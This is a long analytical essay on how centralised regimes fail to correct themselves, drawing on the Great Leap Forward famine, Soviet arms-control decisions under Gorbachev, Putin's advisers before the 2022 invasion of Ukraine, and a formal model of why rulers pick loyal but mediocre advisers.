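The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly, needed peasants to grow far more grain with far fewer workers. Local officials falsely reported that they had done so, and in 1958 China's leaders overestimated the harvest. They did not fully reverse this mistake until 1961, by which time the deadliest famine on record had killed at least 16 million people, most of them peasants. Unlike an unjust practice such as slavery, which can stay profitable for centuries, an overestimated harvest should become obvious within a year, when the grain runs out.

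### Fear before the harvest

In 1956 the premier, Zhou Enlai, argued with Mao about how fast China should industrialise. According to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), the argument ended at a series of conferences in 1958, where Mao attacked Zhou Enlai and the economic planner Chen Yun for "rightist conservatism" until both confessed their mistakes. Henan province's cautious leader lost his post, and Mao promoted an enthusiast to the Politburo, the party's top committee.

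Local officials had already seen that criticising the party was dangerous. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, then turned on the people who offered it. The party branded nearly half a million people as rightists and sent many to labour camps. People were labelled mainly for criticising official policy, especially on grain collection, according to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025).

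He and Wu tested whether this purge made the surviving officials more zealous. They found the number of victims in 1,389 counties, which averaged 180 each. Officials in harder-hit counties were more likely to exaggerate harvests and to leave less than 165 kilograms of grain per person per year, the minimum ration for inactive adults in cities. Going from 55 victims to 226 (the 25th to the 75th percentile) raised the chance of such over-collection by 11 percentage points, and the death rate in a famine year from about 26 to 28 per thousand. That increase accounts for a small part of the famine's deaths, and censorship probably explains why many counties are missing from the data, but the results are decent evidence that fear affected what officials did.

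### A record harvest on paper

On 8 June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tons per hectare, ten times China's average grain yield the year before. Within days officials elsewhere claimed even higher yields. They called making such claims "launching sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. By September the highest claim for rice, from Guangdong, was about 450 tons per hectare.

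Based on such claims, the government forecast a harvest of 525 million tons, up from 195 million in 1957. In November the vice-premier for agriculture told Mao that he had allowed for exaggeration and estimated 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The government settled on 375 million, then cut the figure to 250 million in August 1959 and to 200 million in 1979. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, suspect that even the last figure is about 6% too high. So the leaders took 150 million tons off the forecast when they should have taken off at least 325 million.

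China's leaders then made plans for the reported surplus. The farm workforce shrank by 38 million in a year as people left for steelmaking, construction and the cities. The government worried about where to store so much grain and had peasants sow less of it, so the area planted with grain fell by 13% between 1957 and 1959. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, imagined leaving a third of the country's farmland fallow. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tons in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s.

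### How a false figure empties a village

Beijing told officials to collect 80% to 90% of each area's surplus, which they worked out from the reported harvest. If a village harvests $Q$ tons, reports $R$ and needs $N$ for itself, and the state takes a share $s$ of the reported surplus, the village keeps

$$Q - s(R - N).$$

Suppose a village harvests 100 tons of grain and needs 75, and the state takes 80% of the surplus. If officials report the harvest honestly, the surplus is 25 tons, so the state takes 20 and the village keeps 80. If they report 150 tons, the surplus on paper is 75 tons, so the state takes 60 and the village keeps 40. Exaggerating the harvest by half triples the levy and leaves the village with about half the grain it needs.

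Something similar happened in Guangshan county, Henan, in a case An and colleagues take from the journalist Jasper Becker. Officials there reported a harvest of 239,280 tons, but the true figure was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tons, which was 32% of the reported harvest and 85% of the real one. When they could collect only 62,500 tons, they accused peasants of hiding the rest and began a brutal campaign to find it.

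The grain figures in this table come from An and colleagues. The estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) come from Fan and colleagues and are relatively low.

| Year | Harvest (million tons) | Collected (million tons) | Share collected | Left per rural person (kg) | Excess deaths (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 46 | 24% | 273 | none |
| 1958 | 200 | 52 | 26% | 268 | about 1 |
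| 1959 | 170 | 64 | 38% | 193 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 143 | 47 | 33% | 182 | 10.1 |
| 1961 | 148 | 37 | 25% | 209 | about 2 |
| 1962 | 160 | 32 | 20% | 229 | no estimate |

He and Wu estimate that reports overstated the 1959 harvest by 59%, which makes the reported figure about 270 million tons. The state collected 64 million tons, or 24% of the reported figure, the same share as in 1957. Anyone in Beijing who believed the reports would have thought the state was taking a normal share.

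Hunger then reduced the next harvest, because starving people can't do heavy farm work. In a 2001 draft paper, An and colleagues estimate that leaving peasants 10% less grain cut the following year's output by about 4%. They attribute 52% of the fall in output between 1957 and 1960 to over-collection, 29% to moving labour and other resources out of grain farming, and only 16% to the weather, which the government blamed. These shares are rough. The published version, Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward*, reduced the combined share of the first two causes from over 80% to 61%.

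### Rigid quotas and ambitious officials

False reports may not fully explain the famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person. They also calculated that the 1959 harvest left rural people with an average of about 2,300 calories a day, when about 800 would have prevented mass deaths. Other estimates of the food supply are lower, but still well above 800. If these estimates are right, people starved because the remaining grain was very unevenly distributed.

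Meng and colleagues attribute part of the famine to grain quotas that the government set in advance, based on past harvests, and that took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose the government expects a harvest of 400 kilograms per person in one province and 300 in another. It plans to leave 250 in each, so it sets quotas of 150 and 50. If both harvests then fall by 20%, to 320 and 240, but the quotas stay the same, the more productive province keeps 170 kilograms per person and the other keeps 190. This can happen even if officials report harvests honestly. Meng and colleagues estimate that the mechanism explains 32% to 43% of famine deaths.

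Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas were not normally so rigid. After the floods of 1954, the government cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons and sent it grain. Between 1954 and 1962, grain collection failed to follow changes in the harvest only in 1959 and 1960. The two explanations are fairly compatible if quotas could change when provinces reported a bad harvest, but officials in 1959 and 1960 were afraid to report one. The flood relief also counts against the view of An and colleagues, who follow the economist Friedrich Hayek in thinking that central planners could never have obtained reliable information.

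Ambition may have mattered as well as fear. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternates, who had more to gain from promotion. Under alternates, excess collection was about 3% higher and the excess death rate was about 1.1 per thousand higher. But the journal that published the study, American Political Science Review, later issued an *Expression of Concern* (2023), which lists possible errors that make the core findings unreliable and notes that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used a different method and found a gap three times as large among leaders ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership. A second paper by one of the original authors does not settle the matter, so I would put little weight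 on the exact numbers.

### Lushan

By late 1958 Mao was worried by what he had heard about the Leap. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) reports that he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had led to epidemics, starvation and deaths. He recognised that pressure on officials to prove they were not rightists was a major cause. He wanted officials to stop the abuses without abandoning the Leap, and the government moderated some of its policies in early 1959. When the party's leaders met at Lushan that July, he told them he took responsibility for the chaos.

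On 14 July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter. It praised the Leap's achievements but criticised the exaggerated harvest reports and the backyard furnaces in which villagers made useless iron. According to Fan and colleagues, the letter did not mention famine. Mao circulated it, treated it as an attack on the party's line and had Peng removed. Several people who had supported Peng also lost their posts. The party then began a new campaign against "right deviation", in which it punished more than three million members.

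On 22 August, six days after the leaders left Lushan, the government cut its figure for the 1958 harvest by a third. This conceded much of the criticism of false reports for which it had punished Peng. Mao revived the Leap, officials kept reporting high yields, and grain collection peaked in 1959.

### What Mao knew

Fan and colleagues argue that Beijing did not know about the famine until late 1960. Newspapers printed only successes, and the government had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage. Local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

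To test their theory, Fan and colleagues compared two sets of decisions. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province, and provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to villages. By 1959 provincial officials were selling back more where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not start favouring the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that Beijing lacked the provincial officials' knowledge of where the famine was worst.

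But the test shows only that Beijing did not act, which would also be true if Mao had known and pressed on. The 1959 cut in the area sown with grain is better evidence that the leaders didn't know, since a government that expected a shortage would be unlikely to tell peasants to plant less. But the cut shows only what the leaders believed at planting time, not a year later.

The historian Frank Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao knew of the horror in the countryside from many reports and still demanded more grain. He quotes Mao as saying at a secret meeting in March 1959, "It is better to let half of the people die". Some historians, including Anthony Garnaut, think Mao was talking about dropping half of the planned industrial projects so that the others could succeed. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, rejects the view that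 responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the party leadership, though he accepts that their zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths.

A lack of information explains Mao's decisions in 1958 better than his decisions in 1960. He may well not have known how many people were dying in early 1960. But he had known for more than a year that some peasants had starved and that officials exaggerated, partly out of fear, and after Lushan he made them more afraid. He was therefore largely responsible for his later ignorance. An independent estimate of the harvest, which an AI system could perhaps provide today, would have exposed the false figures, but it would not have made him welcome criticism like Peng's letter.

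### How the correction came

In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders covered up the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Militiamen across China arrested and beat people who tried to flee to the cities, according to the London Review of Books' review of *Tombstone*, Yang Jisheng's history of the famine.

News of Xinyang reached Mao by 24 October 1960. He sent senior colleagues to investigate other regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw, presumably because he no longer trusted official reports. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi went back to his home area in Hunan and learned how false the harvest figures had been.

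The government then changed course quickly. It cut grain collection, sent millions of workers back to their villages, and raised grain imports from under 0.1 million tons in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response earlier, to the summer of 1960, but by then a large share of the victims had already died.

Peasants had known the truth all along. The state depended on them for nearly all its food and most of its exports, yet it did not listen to them, because it could take their grain by force and stop them from leaving. This is a problem for step 3, the idea that elites listen to people they need, which seems to hold only if those people can refuse. The bodyguards and Liu were heard because Mao or his closest colleagues trusted them, and because they had not written the false reports.

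In January and February 1962, more than 7,000 officials met in Beijing to discuss what had gone wrong. Mao criticised himself, faced unusually strong criticism from others and lost much of his influence over policy to Liu. But the correction was partial. The communes survived, Peng remained in disgrace, and public campaigns blamed the weather and corrupt local officials. In 1966 Mao began the Cultural Revolution, partly to remove Liu.

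The delay did great harm. China exported almost 7 million tons of grain in 1959 and 1960, enough to feed about 42 million people for a year at the minimum city ration. He and Wu cite an estimate that keeping the government's 1957 collection policy would have reduced excess deaths in 1960 by 27%. Grain output did not pass its 1957 level until 1966.

### Counting the dead

Estimates of the death toll run from the demographer Ansley Coale's 16.5 million to Dikötter's 45 million, and many historians use about 30 million. The estimates differ partly because researchers have to subtract the deaths they would have expected in normal years. In a population of about 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand removes about 2 million deaths from a three-year total. Officials also left many deaths unrecorded, and researchers disagree about how many to add.

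Estimates of the death toll also depend on the dates used. Most studies cover 1959 to 1961, but Dikötter, writing for Rorotoko, counts five years, from early 1958 to late 1962. The roughly 30 million births that the famine prevented or postponed are counted separately from deaths.

### Would a free press have prevented it?

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Reporters reveal hunger that officials would rather hide, and a government that ignores it can lose the next election. Sen contrasts China with India, which had a famine in Bengal under British rule in 1943 but, in his account, none after independence.

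Both parts of the argument fit the Great Leap Forward. Reporters could have checked the 1958 claims by visiting a few fields. After Lushan, an opposition party could have taken up Peng's criticism when his own party would not.

Critics have pointed to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments, although far fewer died than in China. Sen himself stresses that a free press does much less about chronic hunger, which killed very many Indians without causing the scandal a famine would. Democracies also tend to be richer, so some might have avoided famine anyway.

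China's later history fits poorly with the strongest version of Sen's claim. The country has had no famine since 1962, although it gained neither a free press nor a legal opposition. Meng and colleagues suggest that lower grain collection, continued imports and the end of the Leap's most extreme policies may explain the absence of famine. Grain output per person fell by 5% to 10% several times after that without causing another one.

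## Outside scientists and Soviet arms control in the 1980s

Like Mao's China, the Soviet Union had no free press or legal opposition when Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in March 1985, and a few party leaders made its military policy in secret. Within two years he had halted nuclear tests, let American scientists install instruments near the main test site, and dropped a demand that was blocking a missile treaty. Scientists, some of them American, had argued for each of these steps. But the Soviet economy was also declining, which may explain much of the change.

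### How ideas reached Gorbachev

Soviet and Western scientists had been discussing missile defence since 1957, when they met at the first Pugwash conference on science and world affairs. *Arms Control Physics* (Von Hippel, 1989) reports that these talks sometimes served as an informal channel between the two governments. In 1964, for example, American scientists argued that missile defences would not work against a determined opponent. The Communist Party controlled these contacts. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites records from 1960 in which the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences put a proposed trip to a Pugwash meeting before the party's Central Committee.

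By the early 1980s the most important go-between was Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Academy. Because he had developed high-powered lasers, Soviet leaders asked him to help review proposals for Soviet space-based missile defences, and the reviewers found serious weaknesses. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a similar American plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), Velikhov then set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to American scientists to ask whether they still opposed missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group chaired by the physicist Frank von Hippel, replied that it did, and the two groups began visiting each other.

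In December 1984 the Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain. Velikhov soon became a close adviser to Gorbachev. The Americans had not planned this. In Kurokawa and von Hippel's *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2021), von Hippel recalls that the Americans had never heard of Gorbachev, and says of the Soviet scientists, "we hoped they were influential but we didn't know".

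Research institutes employed people like Velikhov. Roald Sagdeev ran the Academy's Space Research Institute, and Georgy Arbatov ran its institute for the study of the United States and Canada. In *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute*, Spencer calls the people around Gorbachev "brokers of ideas" between East and West. They worked under some supervision. In an interview published by Russian Peace and Democracy, von Hippel says that Andrei Kokoshin, a leading member of Velikhov's committee, seemed at first to be there to keep politically naive scientists out of trouble, but became absorbed in the work.

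### A halt to tests that Americans could check

Gorbachev's first arms-control initiative was to stop Soviet underground nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He meant the halt to last until the end of the year, then extended it through 1986.

Evangelista's sources on the origins of the halt include Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Lown gave a speech, "The Urgency of a Unique Initiative", to the group in June 1984. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, concludes that the halt came at least partly from such groups and not from the Soviet defence or foreign ministries. But Soviet leaders could have thought of a halt without Lown, since Nikita Khrushchev had announced one in 1958 and President Eisenhower had joined it five months later.

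The monitoring is harder to explain without the outside scientists. A 1963 treaty had banned all nuclear tests except those underground, because the two governments could not agree on how to detect secret underground tests. American opponents of a full ban said the Soviet Union could make a test's seismic signal 300 times weaker by exploding the bomb in a huge cavern. Soviet officials feared American inspectors would be spies.

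Seismologists could partly solve this problem by recording higher frequencies than they normally used to study earthquakes. In September 1979, instruments in Norway picked up a distant earthquake and a small nuclear test in Kazakhstan at almost the same time. The earthquake hid the test between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the test appeared as a sharp peak between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, although its yield was only half a kiloton.

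In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. Von Hippel offered to look for Western groups that might support it. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was developing a similar plan. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran suggested that his group and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought the government's approval over the weekend and signed an agreement.

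American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They later put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise. This was a remarkable concession by the Soviet government, which had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl nuclear plant explosion that April probably made Gorbachev more willing to support the project and extend the halt in testing.

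Much of this history comes from people who took part and have reason to be proud of it. Still, the stations are good evidence of outside influence, because Americans helped design the scheme and supplied the instruments and some of the staff. The stations took longer to affect Washington. Reagan never joined the halt in testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

### Untying a treaty from missile defence

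At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered Reagan deep cuts in nuclear missiles if the United States confined its work on SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

Soviet scientists had already undermined the case for that condition. In studies led by Sagdeev for Velikhov's committee, they advised the Soviet Union not to copy SDI, because countermeasures could defeat an American shield much more cheaply. If they were right, the Soviet Union had little reason to let SDI hold up missile cuts. But the government could also use the scientists' criticism of SDI to keep up its public campaign against it. According to Evangelista, Arbatov later thought that the campaign had encouraged costly and unnecessary Soviet responses.

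At an international forum in Moscow in February 1987, the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly argued that the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would never work militarily and that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to the program. Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but was sent into internal exile in 1980 for his dissent. Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986. Physics Today describes his long hunger strikes, during which officials force-fed him and he had three heart attacks, and the campaign that Western scientists ran on his behalf.

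Two weeks later, on 28 February, Gorbachev offered a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty, which he and Reagan signed that December, eliminated all Soviet and American land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The technical advice held up well, since the United States never built the shield Reagan had described. However, the Trump administration has again proposed putting interceptors in orbit.

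The timing suggests that the scientists influenced Gorbachev but does not prove it. Reykjavik had just shown that the old demand would not work, and the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes. Two of the more conservative Soviet leaders, neither of them a follower of Sakharov, had also been pushing for concessions. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, cite documents in which these leaders, Yegor Ligachev and Nikolai Ryzhkov, argued for going further on intermediate-range missiles.

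Gorbachev dropped the condition in stages, at first keeping it for long-range missiles. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, later wrote that he and another senior official insisted on keeping it there, even though the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was ready to give it up by December 1987. The condition lasted until 1989, when Sagdeev was informally advising Shevardnadze.

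### Persuasion or economic decline?

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin, using Russian archives and interviews on both sides. It concludes that foreign scientists and activists were at times crucial in steering Soviet leaders towards moderate responses, because they supplied information and ideas that a closed society lacked. English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) puts more weight on people inside the country. It describes a liberal elite of scholars and policy advisers whose thinking changed over many years and who gave Gorbachev much of the "new thinking" in his foreign policy.

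Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth think both accounts give too little weight to the economy. In the decade before Gorbachev took over, American output had grown about one percentage point a year faster than Soviet output. Defence took 15% to 20% of Soviet GDP, at least four times the American share. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made almost 8.7 million, a worrying gap for generals who expected the next weapons to depend on microelectronics. At a Politburo meeting just before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

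Their cleverest evidence is that many hardliners reacted to the economic figures in much the same way as reformers, despite rejecting reformist ideas. If those ideas had caused the change, the hardliners should have reacted very differently. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that the Soviet Union absolutely had to get out of the Cold War. Such admissions are fairly credible because hardliners who blame Gorbachev for the country's collapse have a strong motive to say it could have carried on.

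This shows that few powerful people had a convincing case for the old policy, but it is weaker evidence that they would have changed it themselves. Soviet officials were used to obeying the general secretary, and Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that this hierarchy and Gorbachev's political skill helped to defuse opposition.

The timing is also a problem for Brooks and Wohlforth's economic explanation. They say Gorbachev began by planning higher military spending, and that his foreign policy became radical only around 1988, when attempts to revive the economy had plainly failed. The budget deficit rose from 2.4% of GDP in 1986 to 8.8% in 1988. The test halt, the seismic stations and the offer of a separate missile treaty all came before then. But these measures cost little, and a leader who already feared the next arms race could have taken them for economic reasons. Brooks and Wohlforth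 accept that ideas may do much to explain such specific decisions.

English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) that economic decline was necessary for reform but far from sufficient, since most of the leadership had been content to "muddle through indefinitely". Brooks and Wohlforth answered in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002) that they had only called retrenchment the most likely response, and that English never said how likely the alternatives were. The two sides agree, however, that Gorbachev won over sceptical colleagues by stressing economic necessity.

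Kramer argues in *Ideology and the Cold War* that evidence from the archives may never settle how much each cause mattered. Even sympathetic accounts of outside influence tend to be cautious. In *Beyond pleasant lunches*, Knight (2026) traces the ideas of a West German researcher, Lutz Unterseher, to Gorbachev's foreign-policy advisers, but says only that they "likely played a role" in a major decision. Most plausibly, decline made Soviet leaders look for a cheaper policy, while scientists and reformers influenced which one they found, since economic pressure alone would not explain technical details such as where to put a seismometer.

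### Why one convinced leader was enough

Evangelista argues that Soviet centralisation helped the scientists. Outsiders have few ways to influence policy in a closed state, but if they persuade the leader, nobody else can easily block the policy.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a proposal's success depends on access. Suppose an outsider with a good proposal has a 10% chance of reaching the leader of a closed state, who accepts half of the good proposals he hears and can carry them out alone. The proposal's chance of success is $0.1 \times 0.5$, or 5%. In an open state, the outsider has a 95% chance of finding an official to take it up, but three separate bodies must then approve it, each with a probability of one-half. Its chance of success there is $0.95 \times 0.5^3$, or about 12%.

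Now suppose that the closed state's leader has a trusted adviser who talks to outsiders, which raises the chance of reaching him to 90%. The proposal's chance of success rises to 45%, almost four times that in the open state. One appointment has made the closed state more correctable than the open one, but a leader who picks advisers mainly for their loyalty could just as easily reverse this.

In Washington, by contrast, senior officials had little effect on how the government handled the American half of the seismic project. They disliked it, but junior officials following ordinary rules made many of the decisions. Export licences for sensitive equipment went through fairly smoothly, but Soviet scientists had trouble getting visas. Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American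 tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but supporters needed six more years to get a halt through the Senate.

Congress acted more slowly, but its decision lasted longer. The Soviet Union resumed testing after about 18 months, while the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. A ruler who can adopt a good idea quickly can also drop it quickly or adopt a terrible one, as Mao did.

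Evangelista found that when the Soviet system opened up after 1989, scientists could campaign more freely but had less success in getting their policies carried out. Military officers in the new legislature defended nuclear testing, and Russian supporters of missile defence could look for American allies of their own. But openness also brought new opponents of testing to the scientists' side, including a mass movement in Kazakhstan.

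If Evangelista is right, concentrating power would not stop all correction. It would make correction depend much more on who had the leader's attention.

### What Soviet leaders needed from other people

Gorbachev faced no voters when he made these decisions, so elections cannot explain why he listened to scientists. But Soviet leaders needed physicists to build weapons and reactors and to judge whether a laser could shoot down a missile. That need helps explain why the party tolerated institutes where people read foreign work and met foreign colleagues. Being needed protected only those who kept their dissent within limits, as Sakharov's exile shows.

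The Soviet Union could stop its own nuclear tests, but it could not end an arms race alone. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, says that Soviet experts sought American partners because they knew their initiatives would also have to work in Washington. Needing an opponent's cooperation gave these experts a practical reason to find out what Americans believed and what evidence would persuade them.

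Gorbachev's colleagues chose him as leader after two elderly general secretaries, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, died within 13 months of each other. This change of leader did not depend on any need for outsiders. Velikhov's committee had existed since 1983, but the test halt came only after Gorbachev took power. Soviet leaders could also see their country's failures without depending on critics, but they needed a rival for comparison. They measured themselves against the United States, and without a richer competitor they might have mistaken stagnation for ordinary life.

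A narrow group whose AI systems could do its physics would have less reason to tolerate a physicist like Velikhov, and a group with no serious foreign rival would have nobody to negotiate with or fall behind. Either group's plans could still fail, and a new leader could still take over. But failure alone had been slow to change Soviet policy. Politburo records from 1980 to 1984 contain many worried remarks about the country's relative decline. Those leaders tried to restrain military spending but left most of the old foreign policy in place.

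## Russia's 2022 invasion and the choice of loyal advisers

One of Gorbachev's close advisers was a physicist who regularly met American scientists. Vladimir Putin relied mostly on reports from former colleagues in the security services when he decided to invade Ukraine, according to an investigation by the Russian outlet IStories, carried by the Pulitzer Center. Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022 and retreated from around Kyiv within six weeks. Almost a million Russians left their country in the first two years of the war.

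One explanation for the invasion is that Putin had chosen advisers for their loyalty and they served him badly. Another is that he understood the risks well enough and took them anyway.

### What Russia prepared for

Historians don't have the reports Putin read before the invasion, so the best guide to what Russian leaders expected is what they prepared for. In the last days before the war, officers of the FSB, Russia's main security service, which also spies on former Soviet states, were arranging safe houses in Kyiv for colleagues who would help run the occupation, according to The Washington Post's *Russia’s Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*. The FSB had also lined up at least two pro-Russian governments-in-waiting, according to Johnson's Russia List's *5 things you need to know about Russia’s intelligence failures*, which summarises the Post's findings. Two days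 into the invasion, the state news agency RIA Novosti published an essay celebrating victory, then took it down.

The Post's material came from Ukrainian and other security services, which had an interest in making the FSB look foolish. Still, the essay was public, and all of this evidence suggests that Russia planned for a short war.

The Kremlin's other expectations have to be inferred. Russia left roughly $300 billion of central bank reserves where Western governments could freeze them, and the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody had predicted they would. The Kremlin probably expected milder sanctions. Putin argued in a July 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests that he didn't expect much resistance, although the essay was also propaganda and may not show what he believed.

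Russian leaders also overrated their own army, and secrecy weakened it. In an article reprinted by Geopolitic.ro (2023), the military analyst Dara Massicot describes a visit that CIA director William Burns and American ambassador John Sullivan made to Moscow three months before the invasion. They told Nikolai Patrushev, one of Putin's most hawkish advisers, that they knew about the plan and that the West would respond severely. The Kremlin therefore knew it had lost the advantage of surprise, but Putin still hid his intentions from Russia's own troops.

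### Who advised Putin

Few people seem to have had a say in the decision to invade. A week into the war, Andrey Kortunov, who sat on a panel of Kremlin foreign policy advisers, said Putin had sidelined him and his colleagues (The Intercept, 2022). Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* describes a decision that came down to a few people who behaved like yes-men. Three days before the invasion, Putin asked his Security Council on television whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin scolded him until he gave a plain yes. Putin appears to have wanted his officials to share responsibility in public rather than give their opinions.

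It is unclear when Putin decided to invade. Burns and Sullivan came home believing that Moscow had already decided, but The Intercept reports an American intelligence assessment that Putin waited until almost the last minute. Both could be right if he approved the preparations in 2021 but gave the final order only in February 2022. A late order would also help explain why so many Russian officials were surprised.

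The FSB's Fifth Service, under General Sergei Beseda, supplied much of what Putin knew about Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022) reported that the service's staff misread information and sometimes invented it, and that senior officials believed them. For example, the staff claimed that Ukraine's regions had no real connection with the government in Kyiv. This account is journalism about one of Russia's most secretive agencies, so it is weaker evidence than the public record.

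The Post was less sure what had gone wrong. In a passage quoted by Hot Air (2022), it said that FSB analysts either failed to see how forcefully Ukraine would respond or saw it and did not get this across to Putin. Better analysts would have helped only in the first case. *No War for Old Spies*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, blames outdated Soviet attitudes, which could have misled sincere officers.

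Loyal advisers can't be the whole reason Putin overrated the Russian army. Many Western experts on the Russian military also expected a quick victory, even though nobody in Washington would have lost a job for doubting it. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Loyal advisers may still explain why Putin misjudged Ukrainians so badly.

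### How repression could lead to worse advisers

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin offer a general explanation. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, call it a theory of "degenerate autocracy", in which repression and bad decisions feed each other:

1. A ruler who jails or kills opponents faces fewer challenges for a while.
2. Whoever eventually takes power has more reason to kill this ruler, who might otherwise return and do the same to them. The ruler now has more to lose by falling.
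3. A ruler with more to lose worries more about betrayal, and so picks advisers who are more loyal and less competent.
4. These advisers make more mistakes. The ruler still fears falling, represses the next opponent, and the process starts again.

The third step needs the most explanation, since a competent adviser could presumably be loyal too. In their earlier paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin argue that a good judge of politics can tell when a plot against the ruler would succeed, while a poor judge is never sure and stays loyal out of caution. The ruler therefore does not have to look for loyal people, because mediocre ones will be loyal anyway.

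In the 2026 version, rivals sometimes challenge the ruler, who is in real danger with probability $q$. Precautions are costly but keep the ruler safe. A ruler who skips them when the danger is real loses power. The ruler cannot see the danger and follows the advice of an adviser, who reads the situation correctly with probability $\theta$. An adviser who sees danger can report it and earn a wage $w$, or hide it and hope that the rival wins and pays a reward $R$. If the danger was a false alarm, the ruler survives and inflicts a punishment $\pi$ on the adviser who hid it. Hiding the danger pays if

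$$R > w + \frac{(1-q)(1-\theta)}{q\,\theta}\,(w+\pi).$$

The right-hand side falls as $\theta$ rises, so a more competent adviser will betray the ruler for a smaller reward.

As an invented example, let $q$ be 0.2, the wage 1 and the punishment 4. An expert reads the situation correctly 95% of the time, so when the expert sees danger, there is an 83% chance that it is real. Betrayal is then worthwhile if the reward is above about 2.1. A mediocre adviser is right 70% of the time, so the chance that a danger he sees is real is only 37%, and the reward has to exceed about 9.6. Suppose that half of rivals' offers are above 2.1 and one in twenty is above 9.6. Each set of precautions costs the ruler 10.

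| In 1,000 challenges | Expert adviser | Mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers the adviser misses | 10 | 60 |
| Real dangers the adviser hides | 95 | 7 |
| Times the ruler falls | 105 | 67 |
| Needless precautions | 20 | 228 |
| Average cost per challenge if falling costs 40 | 5.35 | 6.29 |
| Average cost per challenge if falling costs 80 | 9.55 | 8.97 |

Rulers who can expect a comfortable retirement should hire expert advisers, but those who expect to be killed if they lose power should hire mediocre ones and accept many more mistakes.

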